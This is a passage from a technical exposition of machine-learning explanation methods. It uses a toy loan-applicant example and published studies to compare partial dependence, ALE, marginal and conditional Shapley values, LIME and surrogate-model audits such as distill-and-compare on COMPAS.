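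Apley compared PDPs with ALE curves on 200 points close to the line x2 = x1, with Y = X1 + X2². A decision tree that divided the input space into 100 rectangles overestimated the outcome in the corner with no data, where x1 is small and x2 is large, so its PDP for X1 was much too high at the low end. The ALE curve stayed close to the true straight line. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 noisy versions of the data. They predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful, while all of their ALE curves were close to the truth.

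For model D in the town, we can split X1 into two intervals, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. The applicant (1, 1) is in the upper interval. The model's output for this applicant is 1 when X1 is 1 and −10 when X1 is 0, a difference of 11. The difference is also 11 for the other two applicants, so the ALE curve rises by 11 over each interval. The table compares this with both kinds of permutation importance.

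| Model | Permutation importance (X1; X2) | Restricted permutation importance (X1; X2) | ALE slope (X1; X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0 |
| B | 0; 1.33 | 0; 0 | 0; 1 |
| C | 0.33; 0.33 | 0; 0 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| D | 161; 133 | 0; 0 | 11; −10 |

ALE returns each model's own coefficients, as it does for any additive model. But one of the outputs it uses, −10, is for the input (0, 1), which never occurs. Narrower intervals would bring the queries closer to real applicants, but when two features are exact copies, any change to one alone produces an input outside the data. ALE has an advantage over the PDP when correlated features still vary a little independently, because a small change to one feature of a real applicant then gives an input close to another real applicant. Even then, some extrapolation can remain. Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance scores from ALE, and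 one of them was still far from the true values in their test.

When features interact, an ALE curve also depends on how they occur together. In the broker's model, the predicted gain is the price change times the client's holding. Suppose the holdings average zero, but clients tend to hold shares that are about to rise and to have sold borrowed shares that are about to fall. The PDP for the price change is flat, but the ALE curve is U-shaped. This is because a slightly higher price reduces the average predicted gain where prices are falling and increases it where they are rising. Apley discusses the same formula with correlated features and finds it unclear which curve is more meaningful, since nobody should read either alone when the interaction is this strong.

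### Does off-data behaviour count?

Many researchers think that an explanation should ignore how a model behaves outside the "manifold", the region where real data lie. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, call this principle *on-manifold evaluation*. They argue that if two models behave alike on real inputs, their predictions on those inputs should be explained the same way, even if the models behave differently elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a similar view and calls a model's behaviour outside the manifold "extrapolation, not interpretation".

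Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, ran a test whose results support this side. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A program for detecting outliers classified every point correctly. Each outlier is unusual because its first five features don't match the rest, so a correct explanation should give those five the most credit. Shapley values with marginal averaging failed to do this in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two thirds when there was more. Conditional averaging made far fewer mistakes.

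The detector arguably worked as intended, although Frye and colleagues blame the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. Marginal averaging combines features from different data points, which creates new outliers. The detector flagged these, but they were the wrong points to compare a real outlier with.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the opposite view. They distinguish an applicant's true income from the number entered into the model. The model's output depends only on the numbers entered, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others, however closely the true features are related. An explanation that respects the correlations can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues tested the two approaches on predictions of loan default by changing applicants' features in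 the order each approach ranked them. The ranking based on marginal averaging lowered the predicted risk far more. This shows which inputs move the model's output, but it doesn't show that the applicants would be more likely to repay.

Off-data behaviour also matters when conditions change. Suppose some low earners in the town start to falsely state high incomes, while repayment still depends on their true income, which the tax record shows. For these applicants x1 is 1, x2 is −1 and the correct prediction is −1, which only model B gives. An explanation based only on the old data can't show the bank that the other three models would be wrong about them. Zhu and Apley have a similar worry about two features that have equal coefficients but nearly cancel out in the training data. A method that only divides up the variation in the model's outputs would rate both as unimportant, though they would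 matter once someone began to control them separately.

According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Shapley values that use off-data inputs can change drastically when the model changes only outside the data, while those that avoid such inputs are highly sensitive to changes in the feature distribution. People can also build models whose behaviour on off-data inputs makes explanations that use those inputs misleading.

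Rawal and colleagues also want explanations to reveal when models with similar predictions use different internal mechanisms. In the town, this conflicts with their on-manifold principle, because nobody can distinguish model A from model B by querying them without off-data inputs. Rawal and colleagues' own test of explanations, AXE, measures how well the model's outputs can be predicted from its outputs for real data points that are similar in the features the explanation ranks as most important. In the town, either feature is enough to predict every output perfectly, so AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation of model B that names stated income, which the model ignores.

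The auditor's argument is a good reason to query off-data inputs that might one day occur. It is a weaker reason to average over all off-data inputs, as a PDP or permutation importance does, because these methods treat impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, the same as possible ones, such as an applicant who lies about income. A bank worried about false statements would do better to raise only the stated incomes in its real applications and look at how each prediction changes.

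## Shapley values: credit for what the model uses or for what the data contain

A partial dependence plot summarises a model over many applicants, but a woman whose loan application the bank has refused wants to know about one prediction: why the model put her risk of default at 18% when the average applicant's is 8%. Shapley values divide this gap of ten percentage points among her features.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for sharing out a team's earnings. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and the two would earn 50 together. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, he adds 40. If he starts, he adds 20. His Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 30, and hers is 20. In general, the value of player i in a team of n is

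φ_i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of players who come before i in a given order, and v(S) is what they would earn by themselves.

When the method explains a prediction, the features are the players, and v(S) should be the model's output when only the features in S are known. But a model has no such output, since the bank's program needs a number in every field. The analyst therefore needs a rule for the features that an order has not revealed yet. She could retrain the model on every subset of the features, but ten features would require 1,024 models, and almost all of them would differ from the one that refused the loan. The two common rules average the outputs of the existing model:

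- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's own values of the revealed features. The marginal rule combines these values with the other features of randomly chosen background applicants and averages the model's output, as a PDP does. The conditional rule averages the output over applicants who share the revealed values. Under both rules, v is the average output when no features are revealed and f(x) when all of them are, so the Shapley values add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output.

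SHAP values may have been computed with either rule. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the software in 2017, defined the values with the conditional rule. Janzing and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee then computed them with the marginal rule, as an approximation that treats the features as independent.

### The four models at one input

The applicant (1, 1) has a high stated income and a matching tax record. All four models give her an output of 1, and the average output in the town is 0, so her Shapley values sum to 1.

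For model D, f = 11x1 − 10x2, the marginal rule gives an average output of 11 if we know only X1, because the mean of X2 is zero, and −10 if we know only X2. When X1 comes first, it adds 11, and X2 then lowers the output from 11 to 1, a contribution of −10. When X2 comes first, it contributes −10, and X1 then adds 11. The Shapley values are therefore 11 for X1 and −10 for X2.

With the conditional rule, knowing that X1 = 1 is enough to get the output 1, because every applicant in the town with X1 = 1 also has X2 = 1. The same is true of X2. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so each averages 0.5. This calculation uses the model's outputs only for real applicants, and all four models agree on those.

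| Model | Marginal values (X1; X2) | Conditional values (X1; X2) |
|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | 1; 0 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| B: x2 | 0; 1 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| C: (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| D: 11x1 − 10x2 | 11; −10 | 0.5; 0.5 |

In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean. More generally, in an additive model it is the height of the feature's PDP at the applicant's value, after shifting the curve to average zero over the data. When features interact, Shapley values give information that the PDPs don't. In the broker's model, f = x1·x2, both PDPs are flat if price changes and holdings average zero. Suppose they are also independent, and a client holds 4 shares whose price rises by 3. The predicted gain is 12, and each feature gets 6.

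When features are independent, the two rules give the same values. As features become more correlated, the conditional rule moves more credit between them. Chen and colleagues used the model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean zero and variance one. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.9, their conditional values are 2.45 and 2.55, even though their coefficients are 2 and 3.

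### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. They call marginal values "true to the model" because only features that affect the model's output get credit, and conditional values "true to the data" because features that carry the same information share credit. They tested this in three settings, each with a linear model.

For the first, they used a US health survey of 25,535 people and trained a model to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal value of body mass index was zero. The conditional rule gave it credit because it is related to features the model does use. Those features received less credit than when the analysts left body mass index out of the explanation. So the conditional value of waist circumference depends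 partly on which unused features the analysts include.

In the second test, on loan applicants, the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk more. This result was inevitable because the model was a logistic regression, trained on data from the lender LendingClub, and Chen and colleagues changed each feature by replacing it with its mean. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds of default, so replacing a feature with its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal value. The test illustrates what marginal values measure in a linear model, but it isn't independent evidence that they are the better explanation, and it doesn't show that they would help with a nonlinear model.

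For the biologist's problem, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia, picked 40 at random as the causal ones, and simulated the response to a drug as their sum plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values under each rule. Both rankings found more causal genes than a random ranking, and the conditional rule found more than the marginal one. The lasso may have dropped a causal gene and kept one correlated with it, and the conditional rule can still give credit to the dropped gene.

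The conditional rule cannot identify which gene in a correlated group is the cause, though. In the town, it splits the credit equally whether repayment depends on what applicants state, on what the tax office records or on neither. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, and ranked the genes by its marginal values. This worked about as well as using the lasso's conditional values, and it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

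### The dummy axiom and the case for marginal values

People often justify Shapley values with a theorem that they are the only way to share a total that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency), players with identical contributions must get equal shares (symmetry), a player who never contributes must get zero (dummy), and the shares of two games must combine linearly (linearity). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this theorem cannot single out one explanation, because it takes v as given and there are several ways to get v from a model.

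They restate the *dummy axiom* for the model, requiring that a feature get zero credit if changing it never changes f, whatever the values of the other features. Marginal values satisfy this version of the axiom, but conditional values do not. X2 is a dummy in model A, yet under the conditional rule, learning X2 raises v from 0 to 1. Conditional values still satisfy Shapley's own axiom, because X2 contributes to the game that the conditional rule sets up, even though the model ignores X2.

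Sundararajan and Najmi showed the same thing with data on 442 people with diabetes. A lasso that predicted the progress of the disease used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that, in a fairness review, conditional values could lead an auditor to believe that a bank's model depends on a sensitive feature that the bank kept out of it.

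Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The obvious method averages over the training rows that match the applicant on the revealed features. If her income is 31,417 euros and nobody else's is, the only matching row is her own, so revealing income gives the model's full output. If all her values are unique, the first feature in every order gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same value, whatever the model. Tiny random changes to the diabetes data were enough to produce this result. Analysts can count nearby rows as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the values then depended on how near a row had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose.

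Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule because anyone can change one number entered into a program without changing the others. In Pearl's notation, the expected output after setting the features in S is

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal rule. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right quantity all along, and anyone who replaces it with a better estimate of the conditional average makes SHAP worse.

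Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, made that replacement. They warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and report that their method comes closer to the true Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, including in 1,000 runs on smartphone sensor data, and found that marginal values came closer to the true contributions. The two results don't conflict, because they use different definitions of the truth, and neither experiment can show which definition is better. Janzing and colleagues took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is its marginal value, while Aas and colleagues took the conditional value as the target.

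### The case for conditional values

Critics of the marginal rule usually object that it relies on off-data inputs. Frye and colleagues add that it can hide bias in an explanation. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but the second network's marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

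If X1 in the town were sex and X2 were a feature that matched it perfectly, a bank could switch from model A to model B without changing any decision, but the marginal value of sex would fall from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will conclude that a model uses sex when it doesn't, while Frye and colleagues worry that she will clear a model that reproduces sex through other features. The marginal value shows whether the entry for sex affects the output, while the conditional value shows whether knowing someone's sex helps to predict the output. But if women in the town earn less, sex will have a nonzero conditional value even in a model that uses only income, so this value alone isn't evidence that the bank has found a way around a ban on using sex. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor can also look for stand-ins directly, by checking which features correlate with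 sex.

Conditional values are more closely connected to the outcomes when the model is accurate. Suppose f(x) equals the true probability of the outcome given all the features. Averaging f over the unrevealed features, given the revealed ones, then yields the true probability given the revealed features alone. A feature's credit is therefore the average change in the best available prediction when that feature is revealed. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data.

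This depends on the model being right, because the conditional rule, like a PDP, does not use outcomes. If Y changed to −X1 in the town, the conditional values at (1, 1) would still be 0.5 and 0.5. "True to the data" is therefore too strong a description of the rule when the model is inaccurate.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise, a rule that uses both the model and the density of the data. The paper also weakens the dummy axiom, so that a feature must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. X2 could then get credit in model A, because the density in the town depends on X2.

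### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object to both rules in *Causal Shapley Values*. Like Janzing and colleagues, they define v(S) as the expected output after someone sets the features in S. Janzing and colleagues mean setting only the numbers entered into the model, but Heskes and colleagues mean setting the real features, which also changes whatever those features cause.

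Their main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, although its inputs also include the season. The marginal rule gives the season no credit, but the causal rule gives it some, because the season affects the temperature. If the model instead used only the season, the causal rule would give temperature no credit, because temperature doesn't affect the season. The conditional rule would give the unused feature credit in both cases, because it takes into account only that the two features are related.

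Heskes and colleagues then trained a more realistic model on rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both with a temperature of about 13 degrees. The marginal values were almost the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal values differed between the days because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

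An analyst using this method must specify the causal order of the features and whether features on the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. In the town, both entries presumably reflect the applicant's actual income, so changing one entry would not change the other. The causal values are then the same as the marginal ones, including 11 and −10 for model D. If the stated income somehow determined the tax record, which would fit the town's records equally well, model B's values would be 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1.

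### Doubts about the whole method

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that such explanations generally fail to do what people want from them. They see dividing a team's earnings as a different problem from explaining a prediction, and advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules is not a fatal flaw if people choose the one that fits their purpose.

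Some of the problem remains even when the rules agree. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Half of its applicants have a high income and half have a guarantor, independently. An applicant with a high income and no guarantor gets a loan. Her income alone settles the decision, but the missing guarantor gets a Shapley value of −1/8, because it lowers her chance of approval when it is added before her income. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. The missing guarantor is irrelevant by this definition. The paper proves that for functions with yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one.

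### What the values cannot show about nearby inputs

A refused applicant who sees that her income has a large Shapley value will probably want to know what would happen if it rose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the value may not help her at all. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the credits add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background data.
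- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal Shapley values have both properties, as do integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a model predicts default risk from income alone. It gives an applicant a risk of 10%, and near her income each extra euro lowers the risk slightly. By completeness, the credit for income must be 10% minus the average output. If the average is 5%, the credit is +5 percentage points, and if the average is 20%, it is −10. Changing the model's outputs only for people whose incomes are far from hers could produce either average without changing her prediction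 or the effect of a small raise.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. They show that for any behaviour of the output near the applicant as one feature varies, such as rising, falling or staying flat, and any value of that feature's credit, some model has both. The proof requires some background data away from the applicant and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. So no test of the model's behaviour based on the credit alone can be reliably better than guessing. If a test detects a rising output at least 80% of the time for every rising model, it must also give a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some falling models.

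This result describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 inputs per network, they tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope there, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images.

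The experiment is a little unfair to SHAP in how it tests direction. It treats credit above some threshold as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. But a feature's marginal value can be negative just because the applicant is below average on that feature. At (−1, −1) in the town, X1's value for model A is −1, although raising X1 raises the output. A reader who knew that this applicant's income was below average could correct for this. The same problem may also explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no input can be below the minimum.

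People still read the values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. In the town, both features have Shapley values of zero for model D at (0, 0), yet raising X1 by one there raises the output by 11.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the coefficient can be recovered from the credit if the applicant's value differs from the mean. For very small changes, the slope of the model at the input is a reliable guide. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply querying the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, the chance of finding it is at least

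1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n,

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when features can change together: for ten of them, about 20,000 queries give a chance of over 90%.

The theorem doesn't apply to conditional values, but only because they are not linear in this sense when features are related. In model D, the part 11x1 would get a credit of 11 on its own, but the conditional rule gives X1 only 0.5. Being outside the theorem doesn't help the applicant, since the conditional values are the same for model B, whose output doesn't respond to X1.

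### The two rules in use

Researchers still disagree about which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional rule standard in the field. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used SHAP method for decision trees, use the marginal rule by default. It also develops confidence intervals for a global importance score based on the conditional rule, which existing software did not provide. Given this disagreement, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks researchers to name the rule they used whenever they report Shapley values.

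Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice matters to people who read the explanations. They compared eight rules for unrevealed features, including the marginal and conditional rules. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on cases such as credit applications and suspicious payments. Each participant saw the model's score, sometimes with a chart of Shapley values and sometimes without. The chart had the same design for every rule.

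None of the rules made the decisions reliably more accurate. Conditional values made the analysts more confident, with the odds of a higher confidence rating about 1.6 times as high as with no explanation. For marginal values the ratio was 1.1, too close to 1 to count as an effect. The conditional values were approximations based on nearby cases, and the fast method that computed them picked out the right top feature only 63% of the time, against 80% for the marginal rule. A better approximation might have helped the analysts more.

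## Surrogate models: copying the model or refitting the data

A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of features, that an analyst trains to imitate a complicated one so that people can read the simple model instead. Unlike Shapley values, which explain one prediction, a surrogate can also be used to make new predictions.

A *global surrogate* imitates the model over the whole range of inputs it is likely to receive. For the bank's default model, the analyst would build one as follows:

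1. Take a set of applicants, often those in the training data, and put aside the record of who defaulted.
2. Run them through the bank's model and write down the risk it gives each one.
3. Train a simple model to predict these risks from the applicants' features.
4. Check on other applicants how closely the simple model's outputs match the bank model's.

Fitting a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, except that the bank model's outputs replace the outcomes. The analyst can use any learning algorithm that produces a readable model. A linear model has only one weight per feature, but it misses curves and interactions. A decision tree can represent interactions, but it gives everyone in the same final group the same output, so it needs many splits to follow a smooth relationship. A method called SLIM divides the cases into a few groups and fits a separate additive model in each. Mairhöfer,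 Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of condensing a random forest into something readable, and SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 real datasets with a numerical outcome.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Analysts usually measure the fidelity of a surrogate g to a model f with the statistic R²:

fidelity = 1 − (average squared difference between g and f) / (variance of f's outputs).

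A fidelity of 1 means that g reproduces f exactly on the test inputs. A fidelity of 0 means that g does no better than always predicting f's average output, and a negative value means that it does worse. When the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, analysts often report the share of cases in which the two models' decisions match.

We measure accuracy by comparing g with the recorded outcomes instead of with f. Fidelity and accuracy can move in opposite directions. For example, the lending model rates applicants over seventy as a high risk because of a few chance defaults in the bank's files. A surrogate that leaves out age will have lower fidelity than one that includes age, but it may well predict better for older people.

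### Agreement that comes from the data

In the town, models A, B, C and D all give the correct output for every applicant. An analyst who builds a surrogate from the town's records therefore has the same training table whichever model she copies, and she would have the same table if she used the actual outcomes instead of a model's outputs. A learning algorithm that breaks ties in a fixed way returns the same surrogate each time, with perfect fidelity to all four models.

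The surrogate depends on the algorithm used to fit it. A decision tree needs only one of the two features and might take whichever column comes first. A linear model with a small penalty on large weights gives each feature a weight of one half. Suppose the result is g = x1. The table shows its fidelity on the actual applicants and on all nine combinations of the two features, weighted equally.

| Model | Fidelity of x1 on real applicants | Fidelity of x1 on all nine combinations |
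|---|---|---|
| A: x1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: x2 | 1 | −1 |
| C: (x1 + x2)/2 | 1 | 0 |
| D: 11x1 − 10x2 | 1 | 0.10 |

A surrogate can therefore agree with a model either because it has captured how the model responds to its inputs or because both have fitted the same data. Testing the surrogate on new applicants doesn't show which reason applies, just as it wouldn't tell the four models apart.

The problem is less extreme with real data, but it remains. If two classifiers are each correct for 95% of applicants, they must agree on at least 90%, even if both were trained only on the outcomes. A surrogate with 90% agreement may therefore show nothing about the model except that it is accurate.

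One check is to train the same kind of simple model on the outcomes and see how well it matches the black box. Mairhöfer and colleagues included such a model in their comparison, a decision tree trained without the forest's predictions. In their three classification simulations, this tree and an otherwise similar tree trained on the forest's predictions had the best average ranks for agreement with the forest. In one of these simulations, the task was to recognise digits from seven unreliable on-off segments, like those of a pocket calculator, among 17 irrelevant features. The tree trained only on outcomes matched the forest better than any surrogate did. In the regression simulations, it generally matched the forest less well than most surrogates did, so training on the forest's predictions did help there.

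### LIME: a surrogate for one prediction

A *local surrogate* imitates the model only near one input. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain one applicant's risk score, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Create a few thousand altered versions of the applicant by changing her features at random.
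2. Get the model's output for each version.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear model with a small number of features to the outputs, so that errors on the heavily weighted versions count most.

The linear model g minimises

sum over versions z of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D(x, z) is the distance between the applicant x and the altered version z, and the analyst chooses the width σ. The weights of g are the explanation. For a text, the altered versions leave out some of the words, and for a photograph they grey out some patches.

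With the broker's model from earlier, f = x1·x2, a local surrogate can succeed where a global one fails. If price changes and holdings are independent and average zero, the best global linear surrogate is a constant, with a fidelity of 0. For a client who holds 4 shares on a day when the price rises by 3, suppose the altered versions vary both features independently and symmetrically around these values. The best local linear surrogate then has a slope of 4 for the price change and 3 for the holding, which match the model's own slopes at that point. The surrogate's fidelity is 25/(25 + s²), where s is the weighted standard deviation of each feature across the altered versions, so it is 0.96 for s = 1 but only 0.5 for s = 5.

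Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear model that fits well if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered versions of the input and showing the user that estimate. They also point out that greying out patches can't explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, because the sepia tone is in every patch.

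In the town, LIME can tell model D from model B, which a surrogate trained on real applicants can't do. The usual version for tables changes each feature independently, so it queries inputs with x1 ≠ x2. At (1, 1) it finds weights of 11 and −10 for model D and 0 and 1 for model B, apart from some shrinkage if the software penalises large weights. But almost all of its queries are off-data inputs. Weighting them by distance doesn't prevent this, since (1, 0.9) is very close to (1, 1) but matches nobody in the town.

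Sometimes a model has no valid output for an altered input. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, ran several explanation methods on about 2,000 randomly generated formulas. LIME explained only 39% of them. It failed on the others because it produced inputs for which the formula had no valid value, typically when a feature had a narrow permitted range. Analysts also have to choose settings such as σ, and Carmichael and Scheirer warn that people can adjust them until the explanation "looks right".

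### Comparing a copy with a model of the outcomes

LIME is no use to an auditor who can't query the model. Companies often keep their scoring models secret, and the auditor may have only a table of people, their scores and what later happened to them. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for this situation that also deals with part of the problem of shared data. It uses two transparent models:

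1. Train a *mimic model* to predict the scores from the features.
2. Train an *outcome model* of the same type, on the same people and features, to predict what actually happened.
3. Subtract one from the other, feature by feature, and calculate confidence intervals for the differences.

Both models have the form

h0 + sum of h_i(x_i) + sum of h_ij(x_i, x_j),

with a curve for each feature and, if needed, a surface for each pair of features. The subtraction is easy because the models are sums. It would be much harder to subtract one decision tree from another. The scores and the outcomes also have to be on comparable scales. A risk score from the Chicago police, for example, hardly tracked the actual risk below 350 and then rose sharply with it, so Tan and colleagues first transformed the scores to remove this kink.

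They tested the method on two scores whose input features they knew. One estimates the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

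The other was the Chicago score, which predicts involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said that their model used only eight. The mimic model's curves for the other eight, which included race and sex, were flat. The outcome model did use those eight, so they contained information about shootings that the police model did not use. Surrogates trained on scores and on outcomes can therefore differ clearly, and here the one trained on the scores described the police model correctly.

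This worked because the eight features in the score were in the data and the other eight were not copies of them. In the town, the mimic model and the outcome model would be identical for A, B, C and D. This would correctly show that the scores agree with the outcomes, but it wouldn't help the auditor find out which feature the model uses. If Y were −X1 instead, the mimic model would still rise with income while the outcome model fell, and the auditor would notice. So the method finds places where a model departs from the outcomes, but it can't separate what the model does from what the data contain where the two agree.

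Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They used scores and outcomes that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained for several thousand people in Broward County, Florida. The effect of previous offences was similar in the mimic and outcome models. The models differed for people aged 18 and 19, whom COMPAS seemed to score as low risk although the outcomes did not support this. The mimic model also predicted higher risks for African Americans, and lower risks for white people, than the outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes themselves may reflect discrimination.

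But the auditors had reason to doubt their copy of COMPAS. The copy's typical error was about two points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause.

They therefore tested whether the data lacked a feature that COMPAS uses. If a missing feature affects both the score and the real risk, the mimic model and the outcome model should make large errors about the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. A missing feature could also explain some of the apparent effect of race. If COMPAS uses something that is related to race but absent from ProPublica's data, the mimic model may use race as a stand-in for it.

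An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and miss a racial bias that the black box has. Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic model even if the black box has no such input, and suggest that a flat curve for race would indicate that the black box has no racial bias. But if a bank's model disadvantages one racial group through postcodes, and the auditor's data include postcodes, the mimic model can reproduce the scores from the postcodes and leave the curve for race flat.

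### Turning explanations into predictors

We can also judge PDPs and Shapley values as surrogates, although nobody trains them to imitate the model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that a good account of a model's use of its features ought to contain enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. For PDPs, they shift each feature's curve so that its mean over the training data is zero, look up its height at an applicant's value, and add these heights to the model's average output:

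g(x) = average output + sum over features of [PD_j(x_j) − mean of PD_j over the training data].

ALE curves work the same way. SHAP and LIME return numbers for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer convert these numbers into a curve. They sort the cases by a feature's value, divide them into 20 groups, average the feature's credit within each group and join the averages. For LIME, they first multiply each slope by the distance of the feature's value from its mean.

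They did this for 13 real datasets and four kinds of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated everything for 20 random splits of the data and measured fidelity on cases they had not used to build the explanations. In a second version, they multiplied each curve by a weight and chose the weights that fitted the model best. They also scored the predictors on the real outcomes with the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

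| Predictor | Fidelity, curves simply added | Fidelity, curves reweighted | AUC on outcomes, curves simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |
| Model's average output at each feature value | – | 0.781 | – |
| Additive model trained on outcomes | – | – | 0.900 |
| Black boxes | – | – | 0.917 |

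SHAP's scores differ statistically significantly from those of the other methods, but the difference between ALE and PDPs is not significant. LIME gains most from reweighting because its software shrinks the slopes, which makes its curves too flat. The scores depend on what the explanations contain. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each PDP, the PDPs' fidelity fell from 0.70 to −0.65.

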